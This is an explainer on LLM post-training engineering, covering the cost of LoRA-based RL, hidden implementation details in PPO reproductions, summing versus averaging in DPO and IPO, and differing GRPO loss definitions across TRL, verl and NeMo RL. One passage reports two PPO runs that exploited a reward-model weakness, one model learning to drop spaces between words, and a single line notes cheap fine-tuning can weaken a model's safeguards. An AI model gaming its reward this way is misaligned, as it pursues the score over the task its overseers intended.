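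Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mostly needs to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that RL changes little, finding that a rank-32 adapter could reproduce the accuracy of fully RL-trained models while modifying less than 0.5% of the parameters.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Smaller models also needed larger adapters. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training only scaling vectors with VeRA barely improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

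Adapters smaller than rank-1 LoRA hardly help someone with a single GPU. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model already needs only about 40 MB for training, compared with 14 GB for the frozen weights. The savings are more useful to a company that serves many customers, each with their own adapter.

### Who benefits

Academic groups are the best-documented beneficiaries. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used TRL and two L40S GPUs at the University of Southern California to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, up from seven. Reproducing that version costs $9. The team found it by testing several checkpoints from one training run, and the full run cost $31, including the tests. The whole project cost $526, which a student could still afford.

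In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) had even less to work with. They ran verl on one 48 GB A40 for at most 24 hours, or about $7.20, per run. Of the five models they trained, only DeepScaleR-1.5B improved clearly. It had already gone through extensive RL, and with a rank-256 adapter its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9 to 40.0 percent. Part of this gain may reflect how they tested it, since Wang and colleagues had measured 36.7 percent for the same model before further training. Two general-purpose models improved on easier problems but not on competition problems. The other two, one of them specialized in mathematics, lost accuracy during training at rank 256.

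Developers of models for smaller languages benefit too. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that reasons in Turkish. The team used Unsloth and TRL for supervised training with LoRA, followed by a form of GRPO that also rewarded answers and reasoning in Turkish. The frozen weights take about 54 GB in 16-bit precision, whereas full training would need 432 GB before counting activations. The supervised stage still used four H200 GPUs, partly because the examples were up to 32,768 tokens long.

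There is less public evidence about small firms and hobbyists because most deployments are private. Renting a GPU for a few dollars per run makes experiments affordable for both, though failed runs and data preparation add to the cost. Everyone in these examples started from a capable model that a company had released, so they depend on companies continuing to release such models. The low cost also lets people weaken a model's safeguards.

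### What remains out of reach

Long rollouts are a problem that adapters do not solve. Verma measured how many responses fit in memory at once when one H100 generates with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 16-bit precision:

| Tokens per response | Responses at once |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 239 |
| 2,048 | 120 |
| 8,192 | 30 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

At the longest setting, even one GRPO group of eight responses does not fit in GPU memory. The engine can generate the responses in smaller batches, but this takes longer, and running the trainer on the same GPU leaves less memory for them. Small-budget projects therefore tend to cap response length. Khan and colleagues allowed 3,584 tokens per response, which is too few for many competition problems.

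Large mixture-of-experts models are even harder to train on a single GPU, because all their experts have to be in memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, but its weights take about 62 GB in 16-bit precision, which leaves little of an H100's memory for anything else. Even at 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take about 336 GB, more than four H100s can hold.

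Training adapters for mixture-of-experts models is also more complicated, because each expert normally needs its own adapter. With expert parallelism, the trainer has to gather all the adapters before each transfer. In March 2026, Hugging Face found only a few libraries that explicitly supported this kind of training, including ART and PRIME-RL.

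## Why did PPO implementations for language models disagree?

OpenAI proposed PPO in 2017, and researchers first used it mainly to train video game agents and simulated robots. They soon found that much of its success came from code that the original paper barely mentioned. Open-source developers ran into the same problem when they tried to reproduce OpenAI's work on language models.

### The lesson from games and robots

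Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, which limits each update with an explicit bound on the KL divergence. They ran both algorithms with and without additions of this kind and trained at least 80 agents for each average reward:

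| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Researchers usually compared PPO with the additions to TRPO without them, which gives PPO a lead of 470 points on Hopper. When both have the additions, PPO's lead on Hopper shrinks to 47 points, within the margin of error, and TRPO leads by 224 points on Humanoid.

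Clipping, supposedly PPO's main innovation, also mattered less than expected. On all three tasks, PPO with the additions but no clipping beat PPO with clipping alone. Clipping has no effect at the first gradient step, so the learning rate and optimizer alone determine how far that step moves the policy. The largest probability ratios in the team's runs regularly exceeded the clipping limit.

Different libraries' versions of PPO can also perform very differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five of them with the same settings on 56 Atari games. Agents trained with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL outscored a professional human tester in half of their runs, compared with fewer than 15 percent for RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues suspected serious bugs in RLlib and Tianshou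 but looked for causes only among the other three libraries, whose scores differed significantly in nine games.

One cause was a difference in default time limits. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended each episode after 108,000 frames, while Baselines allowed more. With the same limit, Baselines' average score in the game Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, close to the other two. Matching the limits removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but the differences in the other six remain unexplained. Repeating a study of another algorithm, DDPG, with a different library changed two of the three conclusions tested.

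### Two reproductions of OpenAI's code

OpenAI published code for two early RLHF projects. The first, lm-human-preferences (2019), trained models to write in a particular style, and the second (2020) trained them to summarize Reddit posts.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) rebuilt the first project in PyTorch. The original used an old version of TensorFlow and ran only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs. The new code closely matched the original's learning curves on the style tasks. Hugging Face did not attempt the summarization tasks, because training was brittle and one run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at the price it quotes.

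*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the second project with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It describes 25 details but tests only one, reward whitening, by switching it on and off. For most of the others, it argues from how the detail changes the computation and does not measure the effect on the finished model.

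Even careful readers interpreted OpenAI's code differently. According to the 2023 account, the summarization code stops generating at the end token, which marks the end of a response, and reads the reward just before it. Huang, who also led the earlier project, and colleagues think the code keeps generating to a fixed length, and they read the reward at the end token itself.

The 2023 account also has a sign error in its example of the KL penalty. In the example, the policy's log-probability for a token is 0.6351 higher than the reference model's, and the response's score is 0.4. With the project's initial β of 0.15, the penalty should lower the reward to 0.305, but the example adds it and gets 0.495. A programmer who followed the example would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The project's own code is probably correct, since its learning curves matched OpenAI's.

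### Padding, end tokens and rewards

Sequences in a batch need the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. These must not count towards the positions of the real tokens. In Hugging Face's example, a prompt with one real token and two padding tokens is followed by a three-token response. The response tokens should have positions 1, 2 and 3, but counting the padding gives 3, 4 and 5. The model would then compute probabilities for a text with a gap in it, and the error would affect the KL penalty and PPO's ratio. However, the generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library already corrects the positions. When the developers also passed in corrected positions, generation collapsed.

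The padding side hardly matters when the positions and masks are correct. Switching sides changed the average reward from Huang and colleagues' largest reward model by about 0.0005.

Many programs reuse the end token for padding because models such as GPT-2 have no padding token. Supervised training leaves padding out of the loss, so it also leaves out the real end token, and the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way often keep writing. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

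Using the end token as padding can also make the reward wrong. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training adjusts only the one at the end token. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the last three numbers are −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only 0.65 is a valid score. Their code finds it by looking for the first padding token and taking the position before it. If the end token is also the padding token, the search stops one position early and returns 0.24, the number for the question mark before the end token. PPO then trains on the wrong reward, and the program runs without an error.

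A response that reaches the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1, while TRL subtracts a penalty from the reward model's output. These rules can have opposite effects. One finished summary in the paper scored −3.4, and leaving out its end token would have raised that to −1 under the fixed rule. Under TRL's rule with a penalty of 1, an unfinished response with a raw score of −3.4 gets −4.4.

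### Whitening, starting values and dropout

Whitening subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened both advantages and rewards, but for rewards it added the mean back. In Huang and colleagues' test, reward whitening made summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, chose them less often. Among summaries of equal length, models trained with and without reward whitening did about equally well.

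The formula suggests a possible reason. Suppose every response in a batch has 50 tokens, with a reward of 4.5 at the last token and zero at the others. The mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so whitening changes each zero to about −0.05, which adds a small penalty for every extra token.

TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute variance differently by default. For nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, Hugging Face got a variance of 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch, which raised the lowest whitened reward from 0.05 to 0.14. The difference is negligible in Huang and colleagues' batches of 512 summaries, with up to 53 tokens each.

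OpenAI's two projects initialized the value model differently. In the 2019 code, the value model's output layer started with zero weights, so it predicted zero for every token. In the summarization project, the value model started as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues also copied the reward model, citing earlier work that found this gave better initial gradients. But the reward model's outputs before the end token are mostly negative and meaningless. In their example, the first token has a value of −4.87 and the response scores 0.65. Without the KL penalty, that token's advantage (the return minus the value) is about 5.5, however good or bad the token is. Whitening the advantages removes much of this shared error, so a library that copies the initialization but skips the whitening could train worse than one that does neither.

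Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same weights give a token a different probability on each pass. PPO's ratio is then no longer 1 before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Both reproductions turn dropout off.

The sampling temperature can cause a similar error if code leaves it out when computing log-probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose raw outputs differ by 1. At a temperature of 0.7, it picks the more likely one 81 percent of the time, but code that leaves out the temperature uses 73 percent. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that this mistake made the KL divergence rise too quickly and lowered performance.

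### The same optimizer in two libraries

TensorFlow and PyTorch also implement the Adam optimizer differently. Both divide a running average of the gradient, $\hat m_t$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat v_t$, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. With learning rate $\alpha$, the change to a weight at step $t$ is

$$\text{PyTorch: }\frac{\alpha\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\text{TensorFlow: }\frac{\alpha\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

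$\beta_2$ is usually 0.999, so TensorFlow's added term is about 32 times as large as PyTorch's at the first step. If the gradient and $\varepsilon$ are both 10⁻⁵, PyTorch changes the weight by 0.5α at that step and TensorFlow by 0.03α. The difference shrinks as training continues.

Hugging Face measured the effect by training on responses and rewards recorded from OpenAI's code. After two epochs, the results were:

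| Measure | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The choice of optimizer barely affected the final performance of the smallest GPT-2 model. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version of Adam caused larger jumps in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run. PPO can still work without a correction. Huang and colleagues trained in PyTorch with $\varepsilon$ at 10⁻⁵, and none of the 25 implementation details they list changes Adam.

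### TRL rewrites its PPO trainer

TRL added a second PPO trainer, PPOv2, in version 0.9.3 in mid-2024. The release notes, reposted in NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3*, describe it as "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". According to NewReleases, TRL's developers announced in version 0.11.0 that they would remove the original trainer, and said this was to keep the interface consistent across TRL. In version 0.12.0 they deleted it and renamed PPOv2 to `PPOTrainer`, the original trainer's name. A paper that reports only using PPO in TRL could therefore have used either implementation.

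According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the current trainer follows Huang and colleagues' paper. In a test of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with it, GPT-4o mini preferred 64.7 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 33.0 percent for the supervised model it started from.

Some of the trainer's defaults also come from that paper. In July 2026, the default response length was 53 tokens, the length of the longest reference summary in Huang and colleagues' training data. Anyone who trains a chat model without changing this setting will get very short responses. The documentation recommends penalizing responses that lack an end token, but both this penalty and the stop token are off by default. The developers turned both on for their own test.

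Before v1.0, the developers moved TRL's PPO trainer to the library's experimental module. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in this module may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face's *TRL* lists six trainers for online methods, and the PPO trainer is the only one that doesn't support vLLM, so it is a poor choice for long responses. According to Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison, OpenRLHF and verl both still offered PPO, and verl also supported it for vision-language models.

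### Was PPO itself unstable?

*Delve into PPO* (2023) lists designing rewards and training the agent among the main difficulties of RLHF. By contrast, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, in verl's documentation for version 0.4.1, says PPO balances simplicity, stability and performance.

Some of the trouble clearly came from errors in particular programs, such as wrong positions, active dropout and misread rewards. These errors would also damage GRPO or any other method that relies on the same numbers. Hugging Face had found PPO too brittle for summarization, but a few months later Huang and colleagues showed that careful code could make it work. They trained three model sizes with four random seeds each, using one learning rate for every stage. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones almost 80 percent of the time. The two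 projects used different models and data, so better code may not explain the whole improvement.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs still went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. One model had learned to omit the spaces between words. But both runs earned more reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, so PPO had optimized its objective. The failures came from a weakness in the reward model that any online method could exploit.

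The value model is a weakness of PPO itself. It has to learn during the run, and Ivison and colleagues traced severe instability to a value model that could not keep up with the policy. It also increases memory use and slows training. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO, which has no value model, used 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast, with a similar win rate. A team using PPO can therefore do fewer trial runs with the same hardware and time to find settings that work.

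## Where do DPO implementations differ?

DPO has no value model and generates no rollouts, so many of PPO's faults cannot occur in it. For each preference pair, the loss needs only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each give to the preferred and rejected responses. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* computes the loss from these four numbers in four lines of code. Nearly all differences between implementations are in how they compute the four numbers from text.

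The software joins the prompt and the response, converts them to tokens and looks up each token's log-probability. It then drops the log-probabilities of the prompt and padding tokens and adds up the rest.

An initial loss of about 0.693 shows that the policy and the reference model went through the same calculation, but that calculation may still be wrong. If both share a mistake, their log-ratios still start at zero.

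### Sums and averages

DPO's formula sums the token log-probabilities, but the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning divides that sum by the number of tokens, as *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) explains. A programmer who reuses supervised code for DPO can therefore end up computing the average instead of the sum.

Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and the rejected one 200. Compared with the reference model, the policy has raised the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.02 and lowered that of each rejected token by 0.02. With β at 0.1, the two conventions give:

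| | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred response | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | −4.0 | −0.02 |
| Difference multiplied by β | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.691 |

Averaging has the same effect as summing with a β of 0.002 for the preferred response and 0.0005 for the rejected one. Training therefore keeps pushing this pair apart long after it would have slowed under a summed loss. Raising β to 12.5 would restore the loss for this pair, but two responses of 50 tokens each would need a β of 5, so no single β makes averaging and summing equivalent. The mistake may not show in the training curve, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

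The choice also affects how much each response counts. The rejected response supplies four fifths of the difference in the sum because it is longer, but only half in the average. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, DPO typically works by making rejected responses less likely rather than preferred ones more likely, so long rejected responses can have a large influence.

Some researchers average log-likelihoods on purpose for this reason. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* finds that averaging involves a trade-off between response length and score. Tülu 3 used a length-normalized form of DPO, and GitHub contributor BrownianNotion proposed adding it to TRL's DPO trainer as an option. A β value in a paper therefore means little unless the paper also states whether log-likelihoods are summed or averaged.

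### Prompts, start tokens and end tokens

Forgetting to mask the prompt is often harmless in DPO. Both responses follow the same prompt, and each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so the prompt has the same log-probability in both sequences and cancels out when the loss uses summed log-probabilities. If the loss uses per-token averages, the prompt no longer cancels out. With a 100-token prompt in the example above, the code would divide by 150 and 300 instead of 50 and 200, and the difference would shrink from 0.04 to 0.02 even if the prompt's log-probability had not changed.

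Start tokens are a common source of error because the chat template and the tokenizer can each add one, leaving two at the start of the sequence. The extra token's log-probability cancels, but every later token follows a context that may never occur when the model is used. The first loss is still 0.693 because the reference model receives the same faulty text. TRL made the added start token configurable in version 0.7.5, though it is unclear from the release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*, which trainer this affected.

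The end token comes after the two responses have diverged, so its log-probability does not cancel. If the template omits the token, the loss contains no direct information about when to stop. If only one response in a pair has it, the policy learns to make stopping more or less likely, depending on whether that response is the chosen or the rejected one.

### Truncation and stored reference values

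A length limit can remove the part of a response that determined whether it was labeled chosen or rejected. With a 100-token prompt and a limit of 256 tokens, the 50-token response fits, but the 200-token response loses its last 44 tokens and its end token. If two solutions to a math problem differ only in the final line, and the limit removes that line from both, the remaining texts are identical, so the pair's loss stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero.

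The *CS224R Project Final Report*, by Stanford students in 2025, describes a DPO run that used a 256-token limit and performed worse than expected. The students suspected that the limit was the cause but did not establish this. Cutting tokens from the start of the sequence instead would keep the endings, but the longer response would lose more of its prompt. The two responses would then have different contexts, so the prompt would no longer cancel.

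Since version 0.7.5, TRL has accepted reference log-probabilities stored in the dataset, and Mintlify's copy of the TRL documentation describes a setting that computes them in advance. Stored values are valid only for the tokens and convention used to compute them.

A user might store the reference log-probabilities with a length limit that cuts 100 tokens from a rejected response, then train with a higher limit that keeps them. If those tokens have an average log-probability of −1, the policy's sum is 100 lower than the stored one before training starts. With β at 0.1, the loss for that pair is about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The same error in a preferred response would give a loss of about 10. In this example, the error is visible in the first loss.

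Adapters create another way to choose the wrong reference model. With LoRA, the frozen weights already serve as the reference, so supplying a separate model is redundant or even contradictory. Version 0.7.11 added an error message for users who supply both a reference model and an adapter configuration.

### The IPO correction

IPO (identity preference optimization) is a variant of DPO from Google DeepMind. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses grows, which can lead to overfitting when the labels almost always agree. IPO instead sets a target for the gap:

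$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. TRL added this loss in version 0.7.5, and its code summed the token log-probabilities.

In early 2024, Hugging Face used TRL to compare DPO, IPO and KTO. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, on GitHub, describes how the team trained two models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, with each loss at ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, keeping the learning rate fixed. Hugging Face later revised the comparison because TRL had used a sum where IPO required an average.

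With β at 0.1, IPO's target is 5. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the summed version reaches that target when the average log-ratios differ by only 0.05 per token, while the corrected version needs a difference of 5 per token, 100 times as much. At a β of 0.9, the top of the range Hugging Face tested, the summed target is 0.56 for the whole response. With the summed version, IPO would have stopped close to the starting model, which would have put it at a disadvantage for most of the β values tested.

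The corrected results still showed no clear winner. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades conversations, IPO did well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes. In March 2024, Argilla also told readers to install TRL's development version because of a "discrepancy".

According to the release notes for TRL 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, the developers fixed issues with the IPO loss and results were now consistent. The notes don't describe what the old code computed, so users who had already published IPO results could not tell from them how far off those results were. The same release fixed padding in the DPO trainer and a problem with Mistral models and Flash Attention, a faster attention method, so results from before and after the release may differ for more than one reason.

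IPO's formula is usually written with the probability of the whole response, which implies summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. A programmer who follows it literally will write the summed version, which Hugging Face had to correct.

### Shared code and shared faults

Reproducing a TRL result in another tool does not always confirm it independently. LLaMA-Factory runs TRL's DPO trainer, and according to PyTorch, torchtune 0.4 based its DPO loss on TRL's code. In March 2026, Hugging Face listed OpenRLHF as supporting DPO but none of its variants, and verl as having no preference trainer. A researcher comparing variants is therefore likely to use TRL or a tool derived from it.

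TRL's separate trainers can also share a bug. According to a changelog entry reproduced by Safety CLI, the coefficient for an auxiliary loss was zero in the KTO, ORPO, BCO and CPO trainers. This loss keeps a mixture-of-experts model from sending too many tokens to the same experts, and users who had asked for it trained without it. Comparing one of these methods with another whose coefficient worked would have mixed the effect of the missing loss with the difference between the methods.

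Updates to one framework can break tools that depend on it. After TRL deprecated a parameter, Axolotl needed a code change to make DPO's loss options available again. The change also replaced Axolotl's separate IPO mode with a loss setting under DPO.

### Twenty variants in one codebase

A comparison within one codebase removes many of these differences. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) introduces oxRL, a framework in which the offline methods share everything except the loss. The study's roughly 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models cost about $705 in total. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems.

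Li tested 20 methods, including plain DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. The table shows a selection, with GSM8K accuracy in percent:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 4.3 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

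After correcting for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. With five runs per method and this much variation, a variant had to beat DPO by roughly six points to reach significance, so ORPO's four-point lead could be real. The data therefore do not support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss function changes scores by only about one point.

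SimPO's result may be due as much to β as to the method. SimPO averages the log-probabilities, uses no reference model and adds a target margin γ between the two responses. Li set β to 0.1, as for DPO, and γ to 0.5. The average log-probabilities then have to differ by 5 per token to reach the margin, so the preferred response's tokens must typically be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. As in the 50- and 200-token example, a β suited to sums is far too small for averages.

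The study also had a silent bug in oxRL, which did not pass the random seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so supposedly independent runs saw the examples in the same order. In the main comparison, DPO scored exactly 51.18 percent with all three seeds. After Li fixed the bug and retrained the models, DPO averaged 49.1 percent. The bug also affected the 20-method test, where 12 methods each had the same final loss across all five seeds. Those identical losses are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies, which vary across seeds for every method.

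Li also trained five offline methods on models of different sizes:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, and supervised fine-tuning falls to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, unlike the main runs on smaller models, but LoRA made little difference when Li tried it at 3 billion.

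Answer format explains much of the reversal, because the scores count only answers in the expected format. At 7 billion parameters, a more flexible rule for finding the answer lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises the supervised fine-tuning score by 3.9, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The strict rule also explains the low scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model gets 62.9 percent under the flexible rule.

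The differences nearly disappeared on MATH, a harder test that Li ran at 1.5 billion parameters. Four of these methods and an online method related to GRPO scored between 26.5 and 27.0 percent. With 5,000 problems, chance could produce a gap of that size, so the changed ranking is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Do published gains exceed the effect of implementation choices?

SimPO's developers reported leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following, according to the abstract quoted in Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*. In Li's tests, SimPO was 11.5 points behind DPO on one model and 2.0 points ahead on another. Li used different benchmarks, so these results do not refute the developers' claim, but they show that a lead in one set-up is weak evidence of a lead in another.

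Gains of one or two points are too small to attribute to a new loss without further evidence. Correcting the data order in oxRL changed DPO's score by about two points, with the loss unchanged. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that researchers often treat small MT-Bench differences between DPO runs as noise. Larger gains are more credible if researchers tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method and used the same library version, chat template and length limit for all runs.

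For some variants, it is unclear whether a difference belongs to the method or the implementation. PyTorch's documentation describes SimPO as almost identical to DPO, except that it uses average log-probabilities instead of a reference model and adds a margin. Averaging is therefore part of SimPO's definition, although it would be a bug in a standard DPO trainer.

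## What do different libraries compute under the name GRPO?

*DeepSeekMath* defined GRPO with a loss that averages over the tokens of each response, divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and penalizes distance from the reference model. TRL and verl both change parts of this loss by default but still use the name GRPO. The table lists the main settings in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* and NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

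| Setting | verl 0.5, May 2025 | TRL, June 2026 | NeMo RL 0.7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging of the loss | Over all tokens | Over all tokens | Configurable |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL penalty | Off, but recommended for GRPO | Off | In the loss |
| KL estimator | Several to choose from | k3 | k3 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | Configurable |
| Cap on the ratio for negative advantages | 3 (July 2026 code) | None | Optional, usually 3 |
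| Correction for training–inference mismatch | Optional (July 2026 code) | On when vLLM generates | Off |

The TRL column describes the development version from when 1.6.0 was the current release. Hugging Face had released 1.11.0 by late August, so some defaults may have changed.

verl's defaults suit PPO. To run GRPO, a user has to change the advantage method, raise the number of responses per prompt from 1 and, if following the documentation, switch on the KL penalty. TRL's GRPO trainer starts with eight responses per prompt, but it offered eight different losses in June 2026. The phrase "trained with GRPO in TRL" therefore doesn't identify a loss unless the paper also gives the version and settings.

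### Averaging over tokens

The loss has a term for every token, and the libraries weight these terms in different ways. Suppose a batch contains two responses, one with 10 tokens and one with 1,000:

| Rule | Name in TRL | Name in verl | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then over responses | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
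| Average over all tokens | `dapo` | `token-mean` | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Divide by a constant length of 1,000, then average over responses | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

*DeepSeekMath* used the first rule, which gives each response the same total weight, so a token in the short response counts 100 times as much as one in the long response. Under the other two rules, every token in the batch counts equally, so the long response supplies 99 percent of the total weight. TRL names the second rule after DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for long reasoning.

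The constant in the third rule may not be constant in practice. TRL uses the maximum response length, which the user sets. As of July 2026, verl's source code uses the width of the padded response matrix unless the user supplies a number. If that width changes from batch to batch, the weight of a token changes too, so the code's comments recommend a fixed number.

### Micro-batches and GPUs

A batch is often too large for a GPU to process at once, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Accumulating gradients this way can silently change the averaging rule.

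Suppose the 10-token and 1,000-token responses are in separate micro-batches. If the software averages over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averages the two results, each token has a weight of 0.05 in the short response and 0.0005 in the long one. The user asked for an average over all tokens but gets the original GRPO rule. The same thing happens when each GPU averages over its own tokens.

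Larger micro-batches reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Suppose one micro-batch contains responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens and another contains two responses of 1,000 tokens. Each token in the first gets a weight of 1/2,020 and each token in the second gets 1/4,000, when every token should get 1/3,010. A user who changes the micro-batch size to save memory therefore also changes the loss. Supervised fine-tuning had the same fault, which became widely known in October 2024.

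The remedy is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide every micro-batch's sum by that number. verl's July 2026 code does this, with an extra factor for data parallelism. FSDP averages gradients across GPUs, so with two GPUs the code multiplies each loss by two to cancel the averaging. The code stops with an error if it runs on several GPUs without a total token count.

TRL has changed how it averages the loss. In November 2025, Hugging Face warned that with gradient accumulation, the loss was averaged over each batch's tokens rather than over the whole accumulated batch. By June 2026, the documentation defined the default `dapo` loss as an average over the whole accumulated batch. TRL also keeps the per-batch average as a separate option, `bnpo`, which according to the documentation equals the original GRPO loss when there is one response per device.

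The fault can return when TRL users switch on Liger, an optional library of faster, memory-saving training operations. A contributor found that Liger's version of the `dapo` loss divided by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch, while TRL divided by the number in the whole batch. Liger therefore gave too much weight to tokens in shorter micro-batches. The proposed fix was still open in late April 2026.

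### The two biases behind Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They argued that two divisions in the original GRPO formula distort the gradient. The standard policy gradient for the expected reward contains neither:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

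The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the response. Dividing the whole expression by a constant changes only the step size, but GRPO divides by quantities that depend on the responses.

The first is the length of the response. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, averaging within each response gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Among correct answers, the averaging favors short ones, because their tokens get a larger positive weight.

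Averaging over all tokens removes this difference within a batch, because all responses share one divisor. But the divisor is larger for a batch of long responses, so each token in that batch has less weight than a token in a batch of short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this dependence too by using a constant divisor.

The second division is by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, the average gradient for the question becomes

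$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The update therefore raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. This gives very easy and very hard questions more influence, because it multiplies a question's gradient by 2 at a success rate of 50 percent, by 3.3 at 10 or 90 percent, and by 10 at 1 or 99 percent.

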